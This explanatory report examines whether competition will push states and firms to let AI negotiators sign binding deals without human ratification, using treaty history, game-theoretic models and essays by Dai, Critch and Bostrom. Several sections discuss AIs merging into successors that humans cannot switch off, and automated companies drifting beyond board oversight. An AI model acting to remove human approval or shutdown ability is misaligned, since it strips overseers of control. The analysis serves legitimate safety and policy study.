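# Competitive pressure to let AI negotiators make binding agreements without human ratification

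## What it means for an AI to negotiate with full authority

An AI negotiator is an AI system that bargains with other parties, or with their AI systems, on behalf of a principal, which may be a person, a company or a state. Envoys, brokers and lawyers have long done the same job, and AI negotiators raise the same question of when a deal binds the principal. A negotiator with full authority binds its principal as soon as it agrees to a deal, with no further human decision. If ratification is required, the principal owes nothing until a human or a body of humans accepts the agreed text, which they may also reject.

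Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, want to limit the missiles they keep near their border, and each hands the talks to an AI negotiator. The two systems exchange several thousand drafts overnight and agree on a text by morning. State B gave its AI full authority, so State B has already consented. State A's constitution requires a vote of the legislature, which needs thirty days for hearings and debate. This time between the negotiators' agreement and the humans' decision is the review period. State A could have chosen a middle course by giving its AI a mandate, which is a set of limits fixed in advance (at least 200 launchers, inspections at every base, a right to leave after five years) within which the AI may bind the state without asking again.

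The states may agree on interim terms, which are obligations that hold during the thirty days between signature and ratification, such as a freeze on new launchers. Each state also has an outside option during this period, which is whatever it would get by leaving the talks, including a deal with a third state.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), which laid the groundwork for the modern law of treaties, note that one state will often regard ratification as essential while another is ready to bind itself by signature alone. Under their default rule, a treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented, so the state that is ready to sign must still wait for the other to ratify. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines "full powers" as a document naming someone to represent a state in negotiating a treaty, adopting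 its text or expressing consent to be bound. An envoy may hold full powers for the first two and still lack full authority in the sense used here.

Before the nineteenth century, according to the International Law Commission, a sovereign who ratified a treaty was only confirming that the envoy had held valid powers to negotiate it, and had to ratify if those powers were in order. During the nineteenth century, governments began to use ratification to put the executive's treaty-making under parliamentary control, so the treaty itself needed approval. As the number of treaties grew, states took to exchanging notes and signing informal agreements that bound them at once, and by 1966 they were concluding a very large proportion of their treaties without ratification. They still skip it for most routine bilateral treaties, according to the United Nations, and sometimes choose an exchange of notes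 because it is quick or because it avoids the legislature. States therefore already give human negotiators something close to full authority, but only on small matters.

The thirty days in the example have a real precedent. Under the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, the U.S. Congress had thirty calendar days to review any nuclear agreement with Iran, or sixty if it received the text between 10 July and 7 September of that year. The President could not lift statutory sanctions during the review. But the agreement did not need a vote to take effect, and if Congress enacted nothing, sanctions relief could go ahead once the period ended. State A's legislature has a stronger power, because an agreement there cannot take effect unless the legislature approves it.

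The law already allows machines to bind their principals to private contracts. *Automated transactions; contracts*, a statute of the Massachusetts General Court, allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a model law for systems that can act without human review. It covers contracts made with AI and machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024). These rules apply to commerce and do not settle what authority a state may delegate to an AI.

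### From adviser to full authority

At the low end of the range, the AI only advises. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game, defined by who decides. The Advisor proposed a move, which the human could refuse. The Coach criticised the human's own proposal before it went out. The Delegate acted for the human, who could choose not to use it in a given turn but could not veto its action after calling on it.

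A negotiator subject to ratification has more authority than the Advisor and less than the Delegate. It conducts the whole negotiation, and the human decides once, on the finished package. The human gives up more control this way than it may seem. The legislators of State A can reject the missile agreement, but they never see the several thousand drafts that the two systems discarded, and they might have preferred one of those. With a mandate, the human decides before the talks. A very loose mandate is hard to distinguish from full authority. Any mandate protects the principal only as well as the principal guessed what would come up, and if the other side offers something that nobody thought to rule in or out, a cautious negotiator has to go back and ask.

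An AI's capability does not determine where it sits in this range. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They sort AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A ratifying legislature is roughly an approver, and a principal who has granted full authority is an observer. On this view, the technology does not force State B to become an observer. If State B is forced into that role, the pressure comes from the other parties.

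One published scale deals with diplomacy in particular. Rohan Selva-Radov's essay *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | What humans still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists diplomats on request, for instance by drafting letters or planning trade talks | Every move |
| 2 | Handles particular tasks, such as negotiating prisoner exchanges | Everything outside those tasks |
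| 3 | Conducts peacetime diplomacy by choosing from a list of options | The list, and a narrow objective |
| 4 | Chooses and carries out any policy short of war | A broad objective, and whether to go to war |
| 5 | Conducts all diplomacy, including declarations of war | Nothing specified |

At Level 4, the AI chooses a policy and acts on it without human ratification. Ratification may already be absent at Level 3, which Selva-Radov describes as automation with human oversight. In his example, humans give the AI three options (doing nothing, expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions), and it picks the one that makes further incursions by Chinese surveillance aircraft least likely. The definition does not include any later human approval of that choice, so the AI has what this report calls a mandate.

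The scale also combines the breadth of what an AI handles with the finality of what it agrees to, although the two can vary independently. Competition over speed depends on finality. A Level 2 system could have full authority to conclude a prisoner exchange, while a state could let an AI conduct all of its peacetime diplomacy and still send every treaty to parliament for ratification.

### Value handshakes

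Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything) have proposed a deal called a value handshake. Rival superintelligent AIs would replace themselves with one system that pursues a weighted mix of their objectives. Most agreements, by contrast, leave the parties in existence with new promises between them.

The usual illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which the forum LessWrong quotes in its entry on the idea. Humans build an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet they could fight, but either might lose everything, and both would use resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might destroy a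 great deal before it was defeated. If both can predict the result, they also don't need a war to settle it. Suppose they agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60 per cent. Each then rewrites itself as the same new system, which aims to make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

Alexander compares this with the obvious peace treaty, under which each side takes half the universe. If some material is better for paperclips and some for thumbtacks, dividing the universe by a border leaves each AI with material that would be more useful to the other, so the two must trade. A merged system puts everything to its best use without trading, and it deals with any third party as a single agent. The scheme requires the two superintelligences to trust each other, a condition Alexander mentions only in passing.

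In *trade or merge?*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Dai (2008) compared two ways for a pair of corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation do not quite serve its owners. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is) and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing rival is running.

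Dai concluded that, if this is right, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily, step by step, into a single agent. Minds that cannot merge outright could instead modify themselves to share one objective, but he noted that they might need a trusted third party to enforce the bargain, and no third party remains once only two blocs are left. He has since connected easy merging with competition between AIs in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*.

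### Why a merger is the hardest case for ratification

Alexander's two AIs bargain for themselves, so no legislature has to ratify their agreement. Ratification becomes a problem when a superintelligent system acts for a principal. Suppose the two negotiators for States A and B spend the morning as before, but now propose replacing both states' AI systems with a joint successor, instead of limiting missiles. The successor would take over everything those systems control and be weighted 60–40 in favour of State A. The legislature again has thirty days to ratify the agreement.

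The UN's published text of the 1966 draft articles allows a state to withdraw from a treaty on narrow grounds, such as an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and many treaties contain an exit clause. After a merger of the kind Dai described, State A could declare the agreement void, but the system that used to act for it would no longer exist and its assets would belong to the successor. The parties might try to build a right of separation into the new AI, but they would lose part of the merger's advantage, which came from handing everything over once and never having to monitor a partner again. All the checking in Dai's scheme happens before the new system starts work, and any human check would also have to happen then to be effective.

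The legislators would also need to understand what they were approving, and a contract's "60–40" weighting does not by itself determine how resources are split. If we take Dai's weighted average literally and score each side by the number of its own items, a lump of metal that could become either 100 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 points as paperclips and 0.4 × 100 = 40 as thumbtacks, so the merged system makes paperclips. It does the same with every other lump, except where the metal would yield more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. If every lump is like the first, the 40 per cent partner gets nothing. If each side's score instead grows with the logarithm of its output, so that each extra item counts for less, the same weights split the metal 60–40.

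The terms are even harder to read when the parties hold different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties, such as nations, who share an AI and know each other's beliefs but disagree about how the world works. He proved that giving each party's interests a fixed weight is generally not Pareto optimal, meaning some other policy would look better to at least one party and worse to neither. An optimal policy has to evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs and, over time, shift priority towards whichever party's beliefs better predicted what the AI has observed.

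The shift can be quick. Suppose the weights start at 60–40, and the machine observes an event that State A's model of the world had given a probability of one half and State B's a probability of one quarter. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to 75–25. A second observation with the same probabilities brings the weights to about 86–14. Both states could sensibly accept such a rule beforehand, since each expects its own forecasts to do better. But a legislature that voted for 60–40 would have approved only the starting weights. To know where they were likely to go, it would have to compare two superintelligent systems' models of the world.

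Views differ on whether a principal that insists on human approval loses gains or security to rivals whose AIs can agree at once. One view is that it does, and that the fear of losing will start a race to delegate, in which each party gives its AI more authority because it expects its rivals to do the same. Another is that parties can usually tolerate the delay, and that having to seek approval from its own side can even improve a party's bargaining position. A third is that the parties should settle the matter by making human approval a term of the agreement.

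## The case that slow approval loses to instant agreement

People who expect a race to delegate can accept that a legislature would catch some bad agreements and still expect states to give up ratification, because each state has to weigh its own caution against what its rivals will do. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on whether self-interest could lead countries to halt work on superintelligence, describes and then questions the usual reasoning about AI races, which is that if we stop and our rivals don't, "they win everything". Those who foresee a race to delegate apply this reasoning to waiting for a ratification vote, a smaller act of restraint.

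The argument works only with at least three parties. In the missile talks, State B gains nothing from its AI's full authority while waiting for State A's vote. But if there is a State C that also has things to offer and whose AI can also bind it at once, State B's AI can spend the thirty days of State A's review making agreements with State C.

### What a slow party can lose

State A may lose deals to faster rivals. Suppose State C is selling a year's output of a scarce mineral, and the AIs of States A and B bid for it. State A bids more, but its legislature might reject the purchase a month later, and by then State B may have bought elsewhere. State C's AI could reasonably accept State B's lower bid, so State A would have to bid even more to win the deal while keeping its legislature's right to reject it.

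In commerce, human approval also limits how many deals a party can make. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which compares AI negotiators with the optimal play predicted by bargaining theory, points out that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers with whom a firm could not afford to negotiate individually. A manager who needs twenty minutes to review each contract can approve only 24 in an eight-hour day, even if the firm's AI has negotiated thousands. A rival that skips the review can sign thousands, but its AI's systematic errors will then affect all of those contracts.

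A coalition may also form without State A. Suppose State A has 60 units of strength, and States B, C and D have 40, 50 and 50. While State A's legislature debates a merger with State B, the other three merge into a bloc with 140 units. If each party's weight in a merger is proportional to its strength, State A can still join with 60 parts out of 200 and loses nothing by coming late. But power may grow faster than size. If the odds in a war follow the squares of the two sides' strengths, as they do in some classical models of combat, State A's chance against the bloc is 3,600 in 23,200, or about 16 per cent. If the bloc set the weights by those odds, it would offer State A a share worth about 31 units, roughly half of what State A started with.

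Dai's November 2025 list of neglected AI risks, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the danger that AIs that coordinate well will achieve greater economies of scale, concentrating resources and power.

The third danger is that the balance of power shifts, or somebody attacks, during the review period. Unless the interim terms forbid it, State B can go on building launchers while State A's legislators hold hearings. State C might attack while State A is still deciding whether to accept a defensive pact. Even without an attack, State B's AI has no reason to keep a 60–40 offer open if State A's chance of winning a war falls from 60 per cent on the first day to 45 per cent on the thirtieth. A party that loses power during the review is worse off than one that merely misses a deal, because its outside option has also become worse.

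### Merging with an AI that humans can still switch off

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that any approach to AI safety that tries to keep a system competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, since this is probably an important part of being competitive. A system that writes code and plans campaigns as well as any rival could still fall behind if it cannot join the agreements its rivals make with one another. This argument would hold even if legislatures voted within an hour.

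Dai's example is a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets a human shut it down or change how it functions, and whose successors and subagents do the same. Suppose State A's AI is corrigible, State B's is not, and the two consider building a joint successor. If State A's officials keep the power to shut the successor down, State B has put everything its AI controls under a system that a foreign government can shut down. If they lose that power, State A's AI has helped build a successor that its own humans cannot stop, which corrigibility was supposed to prevent. Dai concludes that such a merger seems impossible.

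The same goes for two AIs that are corrigible in different ways. If each answers to its own government, their successor would have two switches, and either government could threaten to use its switch whenever it wanted better terms.

Ratification is a weaker requirement than corrigibility, since a legislature could approve a merger and give up all control from the next day. Dai's argument is therefore a bigger problem for principals who want to keep control after signing than for those who only want to approve the deal beforehand. In practice many principals would want both, and a legislature is more likely to reject a merger that it cannot later undo.

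Dai also questions whether shared laws would protect slow parties. The economist Robin Hanson has compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect property. Hanson argues that humans could live well if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans. Dai replies that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves. If so, State A could not count on shared laws to protect its position while it deliberated, because its fastest rivals would no longer depend on them.

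Dai put all this tentatively and asked readers whether they agreed. The worry has lasted. Besides the concentration of power, the 2025 list includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints.

### How competition removes slow decisions

Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without any mergers. It tells several versions of a story in which companies buy software that automates management. The companies that automate most work faster, negotiate more creatively and handle more deals at once, and the others fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run with no input from companies outside it. Waiting for human-managed banks wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators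 lose the paper trail. By the time humans are certain that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

In one of Critch's variations, the banks keep their customers by automating themselves, and countries with strict regulations have to loosen them or lose significance. In a much faster variation, automated organisations that bargain by themselves have arrangements with almost every major company by day 150, before governments can coordinate a response. Three of these organisations later avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth's surface and the space above it between them, the kind of agreement among machines that a slow human party would miss.

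Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. A single company that insists on human ratification out of principle therefore changes little. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. Rival companies have stopped such meetings and are winning contracts, so the board tells its AI to carry on without the meetings. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Every board might prefer that they all go back to weekly meetings, but a board that does so alone loses business.

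In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the point to states as well as firms. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, and they think companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. Among states, they see first-mover advantages in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy. They also suggest that financial markets might eventually move too quickly for humans to take part.

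Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle that requires neither a sudden jump in AI ability nor an AI that seizes power. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes machines more likely to take them over. The same could happen in a legislature. If its members expect AI to settle most treaties within a decade, they have less reason to train specialists who could review one, and after a decade without specialists their review is slower and less useful.

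The pressure is most urgent for armed forces. If a rival's automated weapons can strike before officers understand the first warning, commanders who insist on deciding for themselves may expect to lose before they can decide. Both sides might automate even if they would prefer less automation, because neither trusts the other to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who would accept that risk is unlikely to delay an agreement for thirty days of hearings. However, Critch sees some value in slowness here, because a war that unfolds slowly gives people more chances to make peace.

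These scenarios are reasoning about incentives, but there is some experimental support for the psychology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The experiment tested whether they responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race, and falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If governments behave like these players, a state is most likely to drop ratification just after a faster rival has beaten it to a deal. However, the players were individuals in a simplified game, while a government has a constitution and an opposition to slow it down.

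The longer forecasts also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, which share this assumption. If the loss of human influence disrupted the economies that pay for AI, progress might slow, and the pressure to drop human approval would ease.

### A model of speed and safety

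Economists have studied the same incentives in the race to build AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe for everyone, but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and doom is more likely when it does.

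When the number of firms in the model passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This happens because one firm's haste is part of the reason for another's. The simplest argument for delegating assumes the opposite, that a party which slows down alone just loses. A constitution that requires a vote on every treaty might count as a credible commitment to go slower, since rivals can read it and the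 government cannot easily drop it. But the model is about building AI and contains no negotiators, so it applies to ratification only as far as the incentives match.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the effect of timing. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of what is safe, presumably because safety can soon catch up, and both race if it is far ahead. By analogy, rivals might tolerate a week's review but abandon one with a backlog of years. Faster safety research does not remove the danger in this model either, because both firms still race under some conditions even when safety advances almost as quickly as the technology can.

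### The delegation game

A simple game shows when the pressure to delegate outweighs caution. Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to keep ratifying the agreements their AIs reach with other parties. If both keep ratification, neither gains on the other, and each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains *g* from the deals and allies it secures while its rival deliberates, but it loses *e*, the expected harm from a bad agreement that no human reviewed. The rival that still ratifies loses *l* from missed deals, exclusion and exposure during review. If both delegate, their speed advantages cancel out and each loses *e*.

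Let *g* be 3 and *l* be 4. The outcome then depends on *e*.

| Cost of a bad agreement (*e*) | Lone delegator gets (*g* − *e*) | State still ratifying gets (−*l*) | Each gets if both delegate (−*e*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −4 | −2 | Each delegates, whatever the other does |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | −4 | −3.5 | Each ratifies if the other does |
| 5 | −2 | −4 | −5 | Each ratifies, whatever the other does |

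When *e* is 2, State A does better by delegating whether State B ratifies (1 instead of 0) or delegates (−2 instead of −4). The same is true for State B, so both delegate and end up with −2, when both would have had 0 by keeping ratification. In this case, the race to delegate is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

When *e* is 3.5, a state no longer gains by delegating alone, so it will ratify if it expects its rival to ratify. A state that expects its rival to delegate still prefers −3.5 to −4, so it gives up its own review. If *p* is the probability that the rival delegates, delegating yields 3(1 − *p*) − 3.5 on average and ratifying yields −4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so each state delegates if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

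When *e* is 5, a bad agreement does more harm than falling behind, so there is no race because each state keeps ratification even if its rival has dropped it.

A fourth pattern appears if the gain from speed exceeds the loss from slowness. With *g* at 4, *l* at 3 and *e* at 3.5, a state prefers to delegate if its rival ratifies and to ratify if its rival delegates. One state would then delegate while the other ratified, and neither would want to change.

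In this game, a modest improvement in AI negotiators can also make both states worse off. Suppose that *e* is 3.5 and both states are keeping ratification. If engineers improve the negotiators until *e* falls to 2.9, delegating alone yields 0.1, so both states delegate and each goes from 0 to −2.9. The race becomes nearly harmless only when *e* is close to zero, because an AI that serves its principal almost perfectly can sign at once with little harm to the principal.

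States may also disagree about *e*. If State B believes *e* is 2, it delegates whatever State A does. State A might believe *e* is 3.5, in which case it would have kept ratification if State B had too. But with State B delegating, State A expects −3.5 from delegating and −4 from keeping ratification, so it delegates as well. The more optimistic state's estimate therefore leads both to delegate, unless the other state puts *e* above 4.

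*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when states believe they would lose infinitely much by coming second in the race to AGI, they rationally dismantle their safeguards to move faster. The delegation game behaves similarly as *l* grows. If *l* rises from 4 to 53 while *e* stays at 3.5, a state delegates as soon as it sees more than a 1 per cent chance that its rival will.

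In that work and the Chicago model, a catastrophe also hurts everyone, whereas in the table a bad agreement hurts only the state that made it. If both states instead lose 5 whenever either delegates, a lone delegator still gets −2, but the state that kept ratification gets −9, having lost 4 from being slow and 5 from its rival's mistake. If both delegate, each gets −5. A loss of 5 prevented any race when it fell only on the state that delegated. Now that both states bear it, each will delegate if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so, because its own caution no longer protects it.

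An irreversible merger can raise both *e* and *l*. It raises *e* because nobody can withdraw from a bad merger, so the harm is permanent, and it raises *l* because the state left outside faces a permanent bloc with the combined resources of its members. If *e* rises to 8 and *l* to 10 while *g* stays at 3, each state ratifies as long as it thinks the chance that the other will delegate is below about 71 per cent. But *g*, the gain from merging first, may grow as well. If it rises to 9, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and each state loses 8 instead of 2. Very high stakes therefore do not guarantee that states will be careful.

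*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but warns that only the order of the payoffs matters. The same is true of the numbers here. The paper then disputes the order itself, arguing that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think and that it makes opponents more likely to race. Applied to delegation, the first objection makes *g* smaller. The second matters when a rival can see a state's choice before making its own, because a state that delegates openly to gain 1 may soon end up at −2.

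### Whether the premises hold

Dai's argument about corrigibility depends on AIs being able to merge, and they may not be. Current AI systems have no clearly defined utility functions to average, and whatever goals they have are spread across billions of parameters. Engineers already combine models by averaging their parameters, but this doesn't guarantee that the combined model will pursue a fair mixture of the original models' goals. AIs might even be harder than humans to hold to an agreement, because a program that can copy itself elsewhere is difficult to punish for breaking it.

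Those who expect mergers can answer that developers will explore many designs, and that AIs whose goals are easy to separate and combine would have an advantage. They would have it only if merging included some way to stop a partner from cheating. But much of the case for speed does not depend on mergers. An AI with full authority can sign an ordinary supply contract or defence pact in seconds, and a state that needs a month to approve such a deal can lose it to a rival.

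AIs' ability to coordinate may improve gradually, so that people see power collecting in the hands of fast coalitions and can respond before it becomes overwhelming. Humans might also hand over control when AIs coordinate only somewhat better than they do, which would leave the problem of a perfectly united bloc of machines for later. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about gradual change, which people can watch happen and still have reasons to go along with. They would have time to negotiate limits, but they would still have to want to use it. A company that loses 1 per cent of its contracts each year to faster rivals, for example, never faces a crisis that would justify calling for new rules.

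Some critics of the production web story doubt that speed causes the damage. If a company's AI really served its shareholders, it could act quickly and still return its profits to them, or warn the board that the whole industry was heading for disaster. On this view, an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is simply misaligned, and the remedy is better AI. Critch's reply, in effect, is that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it by cutting the regular check-ins that help keep an AI close to its principal's wishes. In the delegation game, the critics think engineers can bring *e* close to zero, while Critch thinks the race itself helps keep it from falling. The critics add that a handful of large states could force a slowdown if their own AI advisers told them that the alternative was destruction.

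The claim that coalitions will form without the slow party is weakest when that party is large. If an agreement with State A is worth 10 to State B, an agreement with State C is worth 4, and State B loses 1 by waiting a month, State B does better to wait for State A and gain 9. Often it can do both, signing with State C tonight and with State A next month. Shutting State A out makes sense only if the agreements exclude each other, or if the others mean to take something from State A by force, in which case a faster vote might not have saved it. But if States C, D and E are each worth 4 to State B and can all sign tonight, an exclusive bloc with them is worth 12, more than the 9 from waiting for State A. The more small, fast partners there are, the sooner a large state stops being worth the wait.

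## The case that delay is affordable and approval can be an advantage

Defenders of ratification give two reasons why a delay like State A's month of hearings may be acceptable. They argue that delay usually does little harm, especially when the decision is permanent, and that a negotiator who needs approval at home can win better terms. The two claims are independent, since a state could win better terms because of its legislature and still lose more by waiting than it gained.

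### Patience when a mistake is permanent

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that, for anyone who values the very long future, even a small reduction in the risk of permanent loss can justify an enormous delay in settling space. The same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice.

Bostrom starts by estimating the potential lives lost to delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, delay matters much less than whether settlement happens at all, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can now affect last for years or decades. If a civilisation could use those stars for a billion years, a year's delay would lose it a billionth of the total. Raising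 the chance of getting there by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, which is about the figure Bostrom gives.

A merger of superintelligent systems could be a choice of this kind, because the joint successor might control everything that came afterwards. By the same arithmetic, delaying the merger thirty days for review would lose about one part in 12 billion of the future at stake. If the review had a one-in-a-million chance of catching a flaw that would have ruined that future, its expected benefit would be about 12,000 times the loss from waiting. Caution brings little benefit in a supply contract, because a bad one expires or the parties renegotiate it.

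This result depends on what the principal values. Bostrom contrasts the view that counts every potential life with a "person-affecting" view, on which we owe things mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who holds the second view has a reason to hurry, because people alive now may die before the benefits arrive, and must weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe. A government that answers to living voters is probably closer to this second view. The result also depends on how much the principal discounts the future. Bostrom allows for a little discounting, but a government that discounts at 3 per cent a year values a benefit three centuries away at about a seven-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the billions of years after that barely count.

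The argument also fails if waiting adds more risk than review removes. Suppose an unreviewed merger has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the legislators of State A would catch a quarter of such flaws. Their review would remove half a percentage point of risk. If tension during the thirty days adds one percentage point to the chance of a war that destroys both states, the legislators should vote at once. Both risks are of permanent loss, so the length of the future is no longer a reason to wait.

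A rival may also be less patient than State A, which helps State A if the rival has nowhere else to go. *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (König and Slapin 2004) applies to European treaties a standard model in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a prize that loses value to them with each round. If State B proposes first, its share is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the fractions of a deal's value that States A and B keep after waiting one more round. With *a* at 0.99 and *b* at 0.90, State B gets about 9 per cent and State A gets the rest, because State B will give up a lot to avoid another round. But State B accepts such terms only while it has no better outside option, and if State C's AI can sign tonight, State B's impatience gives it a reason to leave.

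Someone who cared equally about all three populations might not mind a merger of States B and C, provided the new system treated everyone well. State A has no assurance that it would, and the merger during its hearings could cause its citizens the permanent loss that the hearings were meant to prevent. Bostrom's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for all the parties to wait together than for one party to wait alone.

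### Ways to shorten the wait

Three practical points make delay cheaper than the bare figure of thirty days suggests.

Governments usually take longer to carry out a large agreement than to approve it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Carter decided how to do it only in April 1979, under a plan that would bring prices up to world levels by October 1981. The governments kept nearly every pledge. An extra month at the start would have added little to a three-year schedule. Some of the work can also begin before approval, as State A could survey its launchers while its legislators debated how many to scrap. Agreements about software may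 take much less time to carry out, though. If engineers have already built and tested a joint successor, handing over control might take an afternoon, and the vote would be the slowest step.

Review can also take place during drafting. Putnam separates bargaining from ratification to simplify his analysis, but he notes that real negotiators consult their own side throughout. Robert Strauss, who led the American team in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he had spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and members of Congress as with foreign governments. State A's AI could send each article to the relevant committee as soon as both sides had agreed on it. If the talks lasted three weeks and hearings began on the first day, only nine days of hearings would remain after the agreement.

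But parallel review can save no more time than the talks take, which is one night if two AIs finish overnight. To save more, the legislators would have to start before the talks do. They could, for example, hold hearings on verification and withdrawal, which any missile treaty would have to cover, but preparing this way would be most of the work of writing a mandate.

Mandates are the third way to save time. Under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, the U.S. Congress let the president cut tariffs in exchange for foreign concessions and put the cuts into force by proclamation, without a further vote. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, the executive could move rates only within certain ranges. Presidents used this power to conclude many bilateral agreements in the late 1930s and then the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947. State A could give its AI a similar mandate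 for fuel purchases and prisoner exchanges and keep its thirty days of hearings for arms limits and mergers. If the AI concluded a thousand agreements a year and 990 of them fell within the mandate, the legislature would need to review only the other ten.

It is hard to decide which agreements are grave enough to need human ratification. A hundred small supply contracts, each harmless on its own and within the mandate, could together leave State A dependent on State C for its electricity. A sensible mandate would limit the combined size of the contracts as well as the size of each one.

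### How the need for approval strengthens a negotiator

The claim about bargaining strength comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later reprinted in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling looked at bargains in which more for one side means less for the other. Both sides would be better off with any of many possible deals than with none, so each concedes only when it thinks the other will not. A side that visibly cannot concede therefore has an advantage. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

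Schelling's main example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that he will pay no more doesn't help, because the seller knows he would say that anyway. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more", the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling applied the same reasoning to American diplomacy. Foreign governments expect the president's negotiators to give way when they are free to make the best deal they can. The negotiators can hold their position if a law limits what they may offer and Congress plainly will not reconvene in time to change it.

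Putnam turned this into a theory of ratification. He describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments abroad and with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. Each side's "win-set" is the set of agreements that its domestic groups would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Two negotiators can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A smaller win-set moves the outcome in that side's favour, but if it is so small that the overlap disappears, no agreement is possible.

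Suppose State A and State B are dividing 100 units. Each would accept 20 or more, and they always settle at the midpoint of the range both would accept. State A's share could then be anything from 20 to 80, so it gets 50. If State A's ratifiers reject anything under 60, the range narrows to 60–80 and State A gets 70.

| Least State A will accept | Least State B will accept | Possible shares for State A | State A gets |
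|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20–80 | 50 |
| 60 | 20 | 60–80 | 70 |
| 85 | 20 | None | No deal |
| 45 | 45 | 45–55 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | None | No deal |

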